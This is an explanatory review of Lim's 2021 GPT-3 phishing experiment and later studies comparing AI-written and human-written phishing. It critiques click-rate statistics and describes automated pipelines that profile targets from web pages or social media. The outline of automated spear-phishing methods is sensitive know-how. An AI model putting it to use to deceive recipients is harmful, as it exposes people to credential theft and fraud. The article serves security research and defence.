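# Eugene Lim's 2021 AI phishing experiment and what later studies found

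## The 2021 experiment with GPT-3

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up credentials such as passwords, or pay money. In most phishing, an attacker sends the same email to many people. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person and tailors the message to them. This takes time, so attackers have tended to save it for valuable targets. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) gives the example of Sony, whose executives fell for spear phishing by hackers tied to the North Korean government in 2014. Estimates of the damage range from $70 million to $100 million.

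In 2021 four security specialists at Singapore's Government Technology Agency used GPT-3, a text-generating model from the American company OpenAI, to write phishing emails. Eugene Lim, Glenice Tan, Tan Kee Hock and Timothy Lee sent the emails to people in authorised exercises and compared the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link, with that of emails they had written by hand. In August they presented the results in Las Vegas at Black Hat and DEF CON, two large computer-security conferences. The counts were small and support a weaker claim than the news coverage, which reduced the talks to the finding that AI writes better phishing emails than humans do.

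Lim, who goes by spaceraccoon online, is a "white hat" hacker, someone who looks for security holes with the owner's permission. InfoconDB's *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* (2021), the catalogue entry for the DEF CON talk, lists an award he won at an event run by HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. His three co-authors had all worked on red teams, which are security staff authorised to test their own organisation or a client by attacking it. Red teams routinely send fake phishing emails to employees, and *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021), the slides for the Black Hat talk, described this work as laborious. Lim and his co-authors wanted to know how much of it they could hand over to AI.

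In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully had already presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing tweets aimed at individual users. By Hazell's account it worked six times faster than a person and drew a similar click rate, but building it took considerable expertise and it could produce only basic tweets. By 2021 access had become easier. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 as AI as a service, which meant they could use the model over the internet through OpenAI's interface without training or hosting it. Lim and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at an estimated $4.6 million. Using it cost six US cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it returned an answer in under a minute.

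### The TunaPhish pipeline

The team called its system TunaPhish. It strung two commercial services together and put people at the end.

The first service was Humantic AI, which infers a person's personality from public text and sells the result to salespeople and recruiters. The team gave it a target's LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile or blog posts, and it returned a personality description and advice on how to approach the person. In the example on the slides, which targets Lim himself, the advice was to be formal and objective and to expect clarifying questions. TunaPhish turned this advice into ordinary sentences and added them to an instruction that specified the target and what the email should get them to do. The instruction then went to davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow requests in plain language. Finally, team members chose among the outputs and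 edited them.

The slides include one real output, with only the names changed. In this email, supposedly from a human-resources department, a security specialist is asked to fill in a privacy form. The model had been given no information about Singaporean law, but it cited the Personal Data Protection Act based on the target's location. It also listed the benefits of the privacy assessment, apparently because the personality advice had called for facts and measurable outcomes. The model made clear errors too, inventing a link, setting a deadline in September 2018 and blanking out its own email address. According to SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*, Lim called the result "coherent and fairly convincing" and thought a reader might take the blanked-out address for a human mistake.

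The "AI-written" emails of 2021 were therefore produced with a human in the loop, meaning that a person checked or edited GPT-3's output before it was sent. In the slides, the team describes the raw outputs as impressive but unreliable, but doesn't report how many drafts it discarded or how heavily it edited the rest. The same professionals who wrote the competing emails also decided the final text of GPT-3's, which matters when comparing the model with human writers.

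SC Media quoted Lim as saying that the pipeline improved the team's work by "saving manpower and time", and that the quality of an email no longer depended on the writer's skills and habits. Both claims are plausible, but the slides compare the manual and automated tasks without giving hours for either. The DEF CON abstract in InfoconDB also described the methods as ones that "even low-skilled, limited resource actors could adopt", which was untested because no low-skilled people took part in the experiment.

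### Three campaigns

Between February and April 2021 the team tested its emails in three authorised campaigns, A, B and C. In the first stage of each, every recipient got a generic (or "mass", in the team's terms) email written by the team and then, some weeks later, one written by GPT-3. In the second stage, the people who had clicked on GPT-3's generic email got a spear-phishing email, also written by GPT-3 and designed to collect their credentials. The personality analysis was part of this second stage.

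These are the clicks, as the team gave them in the white paper that went with the talk:

| Campaign | Recipients of both generic emails | Clicked human-written generic email | Clicked AI-written generic email | Clicked AI spear phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 (0%) | 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 |
| B | 117 | 11 (9.4%) | 10 (8.5%) | 1 of 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 (0%) | 2 (20%) | 0 of 2 |
| All three | 152 | 11 (7.2%) | 17 (11.2%) | 4 of 17 |

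The team also counted how many recipients entered data on the linked page, which is a stronger sign of success than a click because some people click out of curiosity and leave. SC Media reported that up to 80% of those who clicked filled in the form. That figure cannot come from the spear phishing emails, because they got no more than three clicks in any campaign. It most likely represents four of the five people who clicked on the generic email in campaign A, although eight of the ten in campaign B would also be 80%. SC Media gave no matching figure for the human-written emails, so the 80% shows that the page was convincing but is little help in judging whether the AI or the humans wrote better emails.

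### Whether the AI emails did better

In total, GPT-3's generic emails drew 17 clicks from 152 people and the team's own drew 11. If the two kinds of email were equally effective, and the two sets of recipients are treated as independent groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23). Researchers usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5%. The data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 2.5 percentage points for the human writers to a lead of about 10 points for GPT-3. The team would have needed more than 800 recipients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed.

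Nearly all of GPT-3's lead comes from campaign A, where it got 5 clicks and the human writers got none among 25 people. The p-value was about 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Without campaign A, the totals are 12 clicks for GPT-3 and 11 for the humans, from 127 people each. In campaign B, by far the largest, the human writers got one more click than GPT-3.

On their slides, Lim and colleagues cited a 2020 benchmark by the training company Terranova Security, in which 19.8% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email. GPT-3's email in campaign A had a click rate of 20%, which is ordinary by that standard, while nobody clicked on the human-written one. Benchmarks from other organisations are a rough guide at best, since click rates depend heavily on the workplace and the pretext. On these numbers, though, the gap in campaign A seems due more to a weak human-written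 email than to an unusually effective AI one.

The recipients were not two independent groups, either, because the same people received both emails. A paired test therefore uses only the people who clicked on one email and not the other. In campaign A, five people clicked on the AI-written email and nobody clicked on the human-written one, which gives p ≈ 0.06. For all three campaigns together, the p-value depends on how many people in campaign B clicked on both emails, which can't be determined from the totals. Across all the possibilities, it lies between about 0.07 and 0.34. Accounting for the pairing doesn't change the conclusion much, but the p-value is never under 0.05.

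Because both emails went to the same people, an unusually gullible or careful group could not skew the comparison. The order still could, since the human-written email always came first and GPT-3's came weeks later. Recipients who had recognised the first email as a test may have been warier of the second, which would have made GPT-3 look worse. Or the second email may have arrived in a busier week, when people read less carefully, which would have made it look better. Sending the emails to half of the recipients in the opposite order would have roughly cancelled out these effects.

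The experiment was also limited by its small number of emails, which adding recipients would not have fixed. Because a generic email is a single text, the three campaigns compared only three human-written texts with three from GPT-3. A good or bad choice of subject could have decided any of these comparisons. GPT-3 won two and narrowly lost one, but even three wins for one side would happen by chance one time in four.

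The result was still newsworthy in 2021, because GPT-3, with an editor, produced generic emails that did about as well as those of professional red-teamers. The white paper's claim that the AI emails "matched or exceeded" the human ones fits the table reasonably well. But in the conference abstract, also titled *Turing in a Box*, Tan and Lim (2021) wrote that the AI emails had "outperformed" the manual ones, which does not fit the table.

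### The spear-phishing figures

Lim told the Black Hat audience that the pipeline "performed even better" with personalisation, reaching a 60% click rate in the first campaign, SC Media reported. That was three people out of five, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The more serious problem is that all five had clicked on GPT-3's generic email a little earlier. Some people click more readily than others, so almost any second email should do better among people who have just clicked than among the whole staff. Comparing 60% in this group with 20% in the full group of 25 therefore doesn't show whether personalisation helped. In campaign B, only one of the ten earlier clickers fell for the spear-phishing email, which is close to the rate at which the generic email had caught everybody in that campaign. In campaign C, neither of the two earlier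 clickers fell for it.

The team could have measured what the personality analysis added by sending half of these people a second generic email, or compared GPT-3 with human spear-phishers by sending half of them a tailored email written by hand. It reported neither comparison. Lim and colleagues explained on their slides that they had sent no human-written spear phishing because the human-written emails had done poorly in the first stage. This makes sense for campaigns A and C, where those emails had caught nobody, but is harder to follow for campaign B, where they had caught eleven people, one more than GPT-3's. The most original part of TunaPhish, the step from a public profile to a tailored message, was therefore never compared with any alternative.

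The team acknowledged some of this. They put "testing limitations" in the heading of the slide with the main comparison, and noted on the spear phishing slide that web browsers had flagged the domain the AI emails used. Browsers show a warning before opening a flagged site, so some people who clicked the link may never have reached the form. The second-stage results may therefore understate how persuasive GPT-3's emails were, though seventeen recipients in all are too few to estimate by how much.

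### Press accounts and later silence

The talk drew a fair amount of coverage within weeks, some of which gave a higher number of recipients than the team had published. CyberTalk's *EXECUTIVE SUMMARY* (2021), published on 9 August, reported that the team sent its messages to 200 colleagues and that a larger share clicked on the AI-generated ones. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, reported "more than 200" colleagues, described the AI emails' success rate as much higher, and ran the story under a line saying that AI can write better phishing emails than humans. The white paper and the slides both give 25, 117 and 10 recipients for the three campaigns, a total of 152.

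SC Media stayed closer to the talk but repeated Lim's own overstatement. It quoted him (under the name "Lin") as saying that the AI pipeline "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of the three campaigns. As a statistical claim, this is borderline for campaign A and wrong for campaign C, where the whole difference was two clicks among ten people, though it may pass in everyday speech. The article did mention that the humans narrowly won the remaining campaign, which other coverage tended to omit. It also described the recipients as volunteers, which the white paper does not do. This matters because people who have signed up for a phishing study have reason to be on their guard.

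Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, drew a different lesson in *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (2021), a short post on his blog. He wrote that the real risk was that attackers could generate AI emails "at much greater scale", not that the emails were as good as human ones. This reading has the advantage of not depending on the click counts. However, the experiment did not test whether attackers could work at scale, because it used only a few hundred generic emails and seventeen tailored ones, and each went through an editor.

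The team said it would run a second round of tests, but no published second round is easy to find, nor is any later comment by Lim on the 2021 figures. InfoconDB's *Eugene Lim*, a later biography, lists the DEF CON talk among his work. The other half of the presentation covered defence, including a detector of AI-generated text and proposals on how providers should vet their customers, and did not affect the click counts.

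Academic researchers who took up the subject after the release of ChatGPT mostly did not build on the Singapore experiment. Hazell, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament without sending them, discussed SNAP_R as a forerunner but did not cite Lim's work. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's emails on 112 participants for *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), did not cite it either. They wrote that the earlier studies they had reviewed created emails but never sent any, although Lim's team had sent theirs two years before and Schneier had blogged about the experiment. Perhaps a search of the academic literature did not turn up a white paper from a hacker conference.

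Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment on 7,741 university employees and presented it as the first to compare personalised AI emails with human-written spear phishing. The 2021 experiment does not contradict this claim, because it included no human-written spear phishing. But they do not cite it or include it in their table of nine earlier studies. None of the four spear-phishing studies in that table has any participants, whereas Lim's team sent tailored emails to seventeen people.

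## Whether AI-written emails beat human-written ones

The 2021 headlines claiming that AI writes better phishing emails than people do were based on 17 clicks on AI-written emails and 11 on human-written ones. Other teams have since compared the two, most of them with newer models and several with far more recipients. Human writers did better when they had more to work with than the model. When a professional and a model got the same instructions, their emails did about equally well, and the model clearly won only with an email about solar eclipse glasses.

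### Human writers with an advantage

In October 2023, IBM published a test by its red team, X-Force Red. The team sent two phishing emails to staff of a global healthcare company, one written by the team's specialists and the other by ChatGPT. IBM reported only that the humans had won narrowly. SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* reports that each email went to 800 employees, and that 14% clicked on the human-written one and 11% on ChatGPT's.

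The gap in clicks has a p-value of about 0.07. Because the published rates are rounded, the exact gap could be anywhere from two to four percentage points, and the p-value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.2. Employees reported 59% of the AI emails as suspicious and 52% of the human ones. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005), so the evidence that ChatGPT's email aroused more suspicion is stronger than the evidence that it drew fewer clicks.

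IBM's specialists had more information than ChatGPT, however. They first researched the company and found that it had recently launched a wellness programme for employees. They built their email around it and greeted recipients by name. ChatGPT was given only the industry, and its email discussed career advancement in general terms under a long subject line that IBM thought might have put people off opening it. A human writer with as little information might have done no better.

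The most quoted figures from the test are the working times, about 16 hours for the humans and five minutes for ChatGPT, but they don't cover the same work. Kosinski and Carruthers later explained in *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot* that much of the 16 hours went to researching the targets, which ChatGPT did not do. Stephanie Carruthers, who ran the test, also told SecurityWeek that she had spent hours working out what to ask the model and that "the first ones I produced were garbage". The five minutes apparently leave those hours out. An attacker could reuse the instructions, so ChatGPT would still save time on later emails, but less than the two figures suggest.

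The human email won by much more in an experiment that Heiding and colleagues ran on 112 people in 2023 and published in 2024. Its writer followed the V-Triad, a three-part set of rules for designing deceptive messages that draws on real phishing emails. Credibility means that the message looks legitimate, and compatibility means that it makes sense for this recipient to get it. Customizability, despite its name, means that the message behaves as the recipient expects, for instance when they press a button.

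The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups, and each group got a different email aimed at Starbucks customers. The control group's was an old phishing email from the internet. The others came from GPT-4, from a person using the V-Triad, and from GPT-4 with the V-Triad as a guide. The team published two click rates for each:

| Email | All participants | Active participants only |
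|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human with V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

There are two rates because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up messages, and some of the others may never have seen the phishing email. For the second column, the team removed everyone who had neither clicked nor answered. This can only raise a rate, since everyone who clicked stays in. The combined email's rate rose from 43% to 81%, which means its group lost nearly half its members, while the human email's group lost only about one in eight. Whether the V-Triad brought GPT-4 up to the human level therefore depends on whether the removed people are counted, and the researchers knew almost nothing about them.

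The human email's lead over plain GPT-4 is unlikely to be due to chance in either column. With about 28 people in each group, a difference as large as 69% against 30% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-4's lead over the old phishing email, 30% against 19%, could easily be due to chance.

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024), an article by the researchers, gives a single click rate from this experiment for each method: 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the combination. Each is exactly halfway between the two rates in the table, so none is the click rate of an actual group of people.

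As in IBM's test, the emails differed in more than their writing. The V-Triad email had a logo and the recipient's name, while GPT-4's email didn't name the university. The experiment shows that a carefully designed email beat a quickly generated one, but not how much of the gap came from the wording.

There is a little evidence on GPT-3, the model Lim's team used. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who asked people to judge whether emails were genuine. Human-written phishing emails fooled them more often than GPT-3's did. But people who know they are looking for fakes read more carefully than people going through their inbox. Also, GPT-3's emails were edited to make them presentable in Lim's experiment but not in Sharma's.

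### The same instructions for both writers

Bethany and colleagues came closest to a fair test of the writing. They worked with the security staff of a large public university in the United States to send simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, one each. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from identical instructions. In one, a supervisor asks for information about professional development, another invites staff to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and the third offers a remote job. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, which is what "lateral" means in the paper's title.

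| Subject of the email | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) |
| Eclipse glasses | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) |

Bethany and colleagues marked the overall difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. That makes the evidence about as strong as IBM's result in the opposite direction. The sample is large enough to rule out a big difference. The data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a lead of about 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4.

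That lead comes entirely from the eclipse email. Without it, the click rates are 13.1% for the professional and 13.0% for GPT-4. With it, GPT-4's advantage is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001) and appears at every stage. More people opened GPT-4's version, more of those who opened it clicked, and 4.2% of recipients entered data, against 2.5% for the professional's. GPT-4 wrote the better email about eclipse glasses, but three emails from each, no more than Lim's team had in 2021, are too few to show whether it would do so on most topics. The paper's main conclusion, that GPT-4's emails were as effective as the professional's, fits the data better than the asterisk in its table, which marks the difference as significant.

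To make the comparison fair, the researchers also made small changes to the professional's emails so that the sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation matched GPT-4's. This helps to isolate the effect of the wording, but it removes the advantage good phishers gain by finding a pretext that suits the organisation. IBM's specialists had won with that kind of pretext. Bethany's result shows that GPT-4 could write up a given idea as well as a professional could, but not that it was equally good at phishing overall.

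Other workplace studies are consistent with this but add little. In the 2026 university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the generic emails also did nearly equally well, at 3.7% for the AI-written one and 4.1% for the human-written one. The largest earlier study they review, by Weinz and colleagues (2025), had 36,699 participants at organisations of different sizes. Czybik and colleagues report that its click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that the AI emails did better than conventional ones in some cases.

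Weinz's team mainly wanted to know whether phishing emails with a QR code work as well as those with a button, and whether a model could turn public information about a company into a convincing email. At a financial company with about 1,500 employees, roughly 21% of the 589 people who got the AI email visited the linked page and 10% submitted their credentials. The AI email was a separate message, not a model's version of the human-written one, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to who wrote them.

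### Why click rates range from 4% to 80%

GPT-4 wrote emails for both Heiding's and Bethany's experiments. At least 30% of recipients clicked in Heiding's and 12% in Bethany's. The model was the same, so the difference must come largely from the people, the emails' subjects and how the researchers ran the tests.

Heiding's participants had volunteered for a study, expected targeted marketing emails from it and had been promised a gift card, so an email offering one was close to what they expected. Those who did not click got it again three days later. Bethany's recipients were employees of an organisation that runs phishing exercises every month. Czybik's recipients had received a warning and training material a week before the first emails went out. They clicked on the human-written generic email at a rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises that used similar messages at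 the same university in 2024. Czybik and colleagues thought that staff may have become more careful, but also that more of them may have been on holiday.

The subject of the email matters even more. In Bethany's experiment, the professional's click rate rose from 4.5% for the job offer to 21.7% for the supervisor's request, almost a fivefold difference with the same writer and workforce. No gap between the professional and GPT-4 was nearly as large. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun's *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, also found that success rates varied between simulated emails. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations and found large differences between organisations as well as between scenarios, so one employer's click rate is a poor guide to another's.

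Click rates also depend on which emails researchers count. Bethany's and Czybik's teams arranged for their messages to get past the mail filters, which would block some of a real attacker's emails. Researchers also divide the clicks by different totals. In Bethany's experiment, 11.5% of all employees clicked, compared with 22.9% of those who opened the email. Weinz's team counted only people who opened the email, which by itself could double a rate.

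A high click rate for an AI email means little unless a human-written email went to similar people under the same conditions. In a second trial by Heiding's team, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate* (2026), AI-generated spear phishing and emails by human experts both reached 54%. The AI rate was well above the 30% to 44% of 2023, but since the human experts did equally well, the increase does not by itself show that AI emails had improved.

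### Persuasion in conversation

Outside phishing, there is now strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested conversational AI against people with both the skill and the incentive to persuade. The AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

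Hackenburg's result bears more directly on scams in which the attacker and victim exchange many messages than on whether AI writes better phishing emails. In a conversation, a model can draw out the other person's views and answer each objection. A phishing email usually has one chance with a reader who may only glance at it, and it needs only to seem routine for long enough to get a click.

Bethany and colleagues asked the 463 employees who had entered data why they did so, but only 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 4.77 with the statement that the internal email address had influenced their decision to trust the message, and 3.43 with a similar statement about its urgency. People are not always good judges of their own motives. Still, if the sender's address is the main reason people trust an email, even a much better writer has limited room to improve on a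 competent one. This may be partly why GPT-4 and the professional had such similar results.

The models in these comparisons of generic emails are also old. The newest is GPT-4o, which wrote Czybik's generic email and which OpenAI released in May 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones can probably at least match professionals.

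## Automated research on targets and personalised emails

The 2021 experiment raised the prospect that attackers could personalise every email in a mass campaign. TunaPhish was still some way from this, since people had to find the material on each target and edit the drafts. As Schneier's post on the experiment noted, both kinds of email also came from "office insiders", who can strike the right tone more easily than an outside attacker.

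Later researchers automated the remaining steps, and by 2026 one team's system needed only an email address to produce a personalised email. The team reported that the system's emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, though the real increase was probably smaller. A human specialist with the same information did much better, but the experiment used small models.

### From Wikipedia pages to email addresses

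Hazell automated the research on British MPs elected in 2019, who already had public biographies. GPT-4 wrote a short program that downloaded their Wikipedia pages, and GPT-3.5 turned each page into a brief biography. The models then wrote emails that mentioned details such as the MP's region, party and interests. In Hazell's examples, GPT-3's email could have gone to any MP, while GPT-4's mentioned the recipient's work in Central Asia and trade-union family.

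Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours to set up the process and generate hundreds of emails. This gives some support to the claim by Lim's team that low-skilled attackers could use such methods. The emails were cheap and fairly plausible, but Hazell sent none of them, so the study doesn't show whether they would have worked.

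Hazell argues that if researching a target costs a few cents instead of taking hours, it becomes worthwhile for attackers to send tailored emails to ordinary employees, not just to the most valuable targets.

Ordinary employees rarely have a Wikipedia page, however. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built an agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine on its own. The agent ran on GPT-4o and searched the web for information about each volunteer in the study, reading pages until it had enough for a profile, usually after two to five sources. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% covered the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described someone else.

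The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it much easier for the agent to distinguish them from other people with the same name. With only a name, it would probably have made more mistakes.

Research and writing together cost about four cents per email. Team members who did the same work by hand for four targets took about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research.

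Czybik and colleagues, who presented their university experiment at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, gave their system only email addresses. It searched the web for each address and passed the first five results to small open-weight models. These extracted the relevant text, wrote a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and composed the email. Each email took about 45 seconds on a single graphics card and cost about three cents. TunaPhish had depended on two companies that could have cut off a suspicious customer, but no provider could see what these models were writing. The researchers read every email before it went out, but only to remove inappropriate ones, and they found four.

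The search found information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, so the system couldn't personalise emails to the other 48%. Universities tend to publish more about their staff than companies do, so the share might be lower at companies. An attacker who relies on a simple web search therefore still can't personalise every email in a mass campaign.

Social media could fill some of the gap. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, used five models to turn the public Instagram posts of 200 people into 17,916 emails, none of which they sent. The models looked for interests, relationships, moods and recent events in both captions and pictures. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough, because further posts added little new information. But an email usually included only one or two details from the person's posts,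 and the models invented most of the other names and places.

| Study | Information to start from | Human part in the AI emails | Cost per email | Personalised AI emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Social-media profile or blog posts | Chose and edited drafts | Not reported | 17 |
| Hazell | Wikipedia page | None reported | Under 1 cent to a few cents | 0 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Name, university and field | None for one group, checks and edits for another | About 4 cents | 51 |
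| Czybik and colleagues | Email address | Removed inappropriate emails | About 3 cents | 3,310 |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | Instagram posts | None reported | Under 1 cent | 0 |

### Whether AI matched human experts

Heiding and colleagues reported that their fully automated emails performed on par with those of human experts. They released this result in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2026. They had recruited 101 students and other people with university ties and assigned them at random to four groups. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

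| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| AI, fully automated | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with a human in the loop | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The automated emails clearly beat the control, a lightly adapted spam message about a research workshop (p ≈ 0.003). But the control had a different subject and was cruder overall, so the gap doesn't show how much the research on each target contributed.

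The evidence that the AI emails did as well as the experts' is much weaker. With groups this small, the data are compatible with a true lead of more than 25 percentage points for either side. The researchers planned the sample size to detect large effects, such as the difference between the AI emails and the control, and it was too small to show that two good methods are equally effective.

The experts, who were members of the research team, wrote one email and sent it to the whole group with only the name changed. In it, a distinguished researcher invites the recipient to join a cross-disciplinary project with a limited number of places. Each AI email was based on a profile of its recipient. The trial therefore compared AI spear phishing with something close to a good generic email, and found no sign that individual research worked better than a well-chosen pretext. The researchers expected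 their single text to do worse with a more varied audience, but did not test this.

A formatting mistake may also have inflated the experts' 54% click rate. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link ran on to the end of the message instead of stopping after a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), but if the longer link did attract clicks, the AI may have outperformed the experts.

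Adding a human editor made no visible difference. The editors changed the text of 48% of the emails in their group, but three-quarters of these edits were minor, such as replacing a word or two. By 2024, TunaPhish's editing step had become nearly unnecessary, at least for emails like these.

Czybik and colleagues ran the comparison that this trial lacked by having a senior researcher with expertise in phishing write individual emails to 100 randomly chosen employees. The researcher spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each email, had the same information as the models, and chose from the same invented senders. Of the researcher's 99 emails that arrived, 24 drew a click (24.2%), compared with 330 of the 3,177 AI emails that arrived (10.4%). The paper gives the AI rate as 10.0% because it divides those clicks by all 3,310 AI emails sent, although it divides the clicks on the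 other emails by the number delivered.

This lead is far too large to attribute to chance, even though the human rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. But it comes from a single writer, who may have been unusually good. The AI models were also weak, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), while leading commercial models are much larger. The team used small models partly because the university's privacy rules required it to process the data locally. In a small side trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better target profiles.

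In the experiment, a specialist beat small models that fit on one graphics card, but this doesn't show how the best current models would compare. A strong model might well do better than a person with seven minutes per email, so the experiment doesn't support Czybik and colleagues' claim that the human rate is an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve.

### How much personalisation added

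Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation increased the click rate by a factor of 2.74. This figure matches the click rate for all spear phishing emails, including those written by humans, divided by the rate for all generic emails. For the AI emails alone, the factor is about 2.6.

The bigger problem is that the two sides of this comparison consist of different people. Everyone who got a spear-phishing email had public information online, because the system could not have written one otherwise. About 85% of those who got a generic email had none. The team anticipated this and also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information. The appendix gives the clicks for each group, here as shares of the emails delivered:

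| Email | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | None sent |
| Human spear phishing | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | None sent |
| AI generic | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Human generic | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

People with public information were more likely to click on generic emails too. Their combined click rate for the two generic emails was 5.9%, compared with 3.6% for everyone else, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. This may be because they use their work email more. A larger share of the emails to people without public information never arrived, which suggests that this group included more abandoned accounts.

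Among people with public information, AI spear phishing drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic emails (10.4% against 5.9%). Because only 32 people in the generic groups clicked, the true factor could be from about 1.25 to 2.5. The factor was only 1.5 against the AI-written generic email alone, and that difference is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). The evidence that the personalised emails did better is good overall, but they probably came closer to doubling clicks than tripling them.

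Some of that gain may also have come from the topics of the emails. The generic emails were a survey about internal communication and a password notice for a file-sharing service. The personalised ones mostly offered things that academics value, such as conference invitations and research collaborations. In Heiding's trial, such an offer reached 54% without any research on individuals. To isolate the effect of personalisation, Czybik's team would have had to send some employees a conference invitation without personal details.

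### Why the longest profiles worked worst

Czybik and colleagues tested whether AI spear phishing emails are more convincing when the system has more information about its target. They divided the recipients into three groups of about equal size, based on the length of their target profiles. The click rates were 12.7% for short profiles and 12.1% for medium ones, but only 6.3% for long ones.

People with long profiles clicked on the two generic emails at a combined rate of 5.5%, the same as people with short profiles. Personalisation added almost nothing to their click rate (6.3% against 5.5%) but roughly doubled it for everyone else (12.4% against 6.0%). This suggests that the problem lay in the personalised emails, not that people with long profiles were more careful, but it is not conclusive because each group had only ten or so clicks on generic emails.

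The researchers attribute this to the models handling large amounts of information badly. When the models had little information, they stuck to the few known facts and often repeated them word for word. With more, they paraphrased, left out details and drifted towards other topics. When the team compared vocabulary, the long profiles resembled their source web pages much less than the short ones did. Emails based on long profiles also shared fewer key terms with the profile, but the difference was small. Some 70% of them had almost no key terms in common with it, compared with 65% for short profiles.

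Such a small difference can hardly explain why the click rate halved. Errors may have contributed, since the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and a longer profile has more room for mistakes. Academics with a large online presence may also get so many unsolicited conference invitations that they ignore them by habit. The generic emails would not have shown this, because neither was such an invitation.

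Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, examined more closely when personal details help. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, and GPT-4o then wrote each of them phishing emails at four levels of detail. At the lowest level, the emails used only the person's workplace. The next levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague's first name and a project they shared. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

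People said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses at the lowest level of personalisation and 43.0% at the highest. The figure was about 36% at both levels in between, which is not clearly different from the lowest. These are stated intentions in a survey and can't be compared with click rates. Among people who said they would not open the link, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% to 28%. If employees behaved the same way at work, security staff would hear less often about the most personalised attacks.

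Participants also explained why they found some emails the most convincing and others the least. Two-thirds of their comments on personal details were favourable, usually because the email matched their actual work. The remaining third were mostly about details that were wrong or vague. One participant who was asked for lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". Accurate details did not always help, because some participants said that a colleague would have called or used Microsoft Teams instead of emailing. Of the 62 comments about the choice of channel, 58 were negative.

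This fits the pattern at Braunschweig. In Francia's survey, participants supplied the details and the model had to include them, so more detail usually meant more accurate detail. In Czybik's experiment, small models had to find the facts in web pages, summarise them and decide which to use, so a longer profile did not guarantee that the email contained anything the recipient would recognise.

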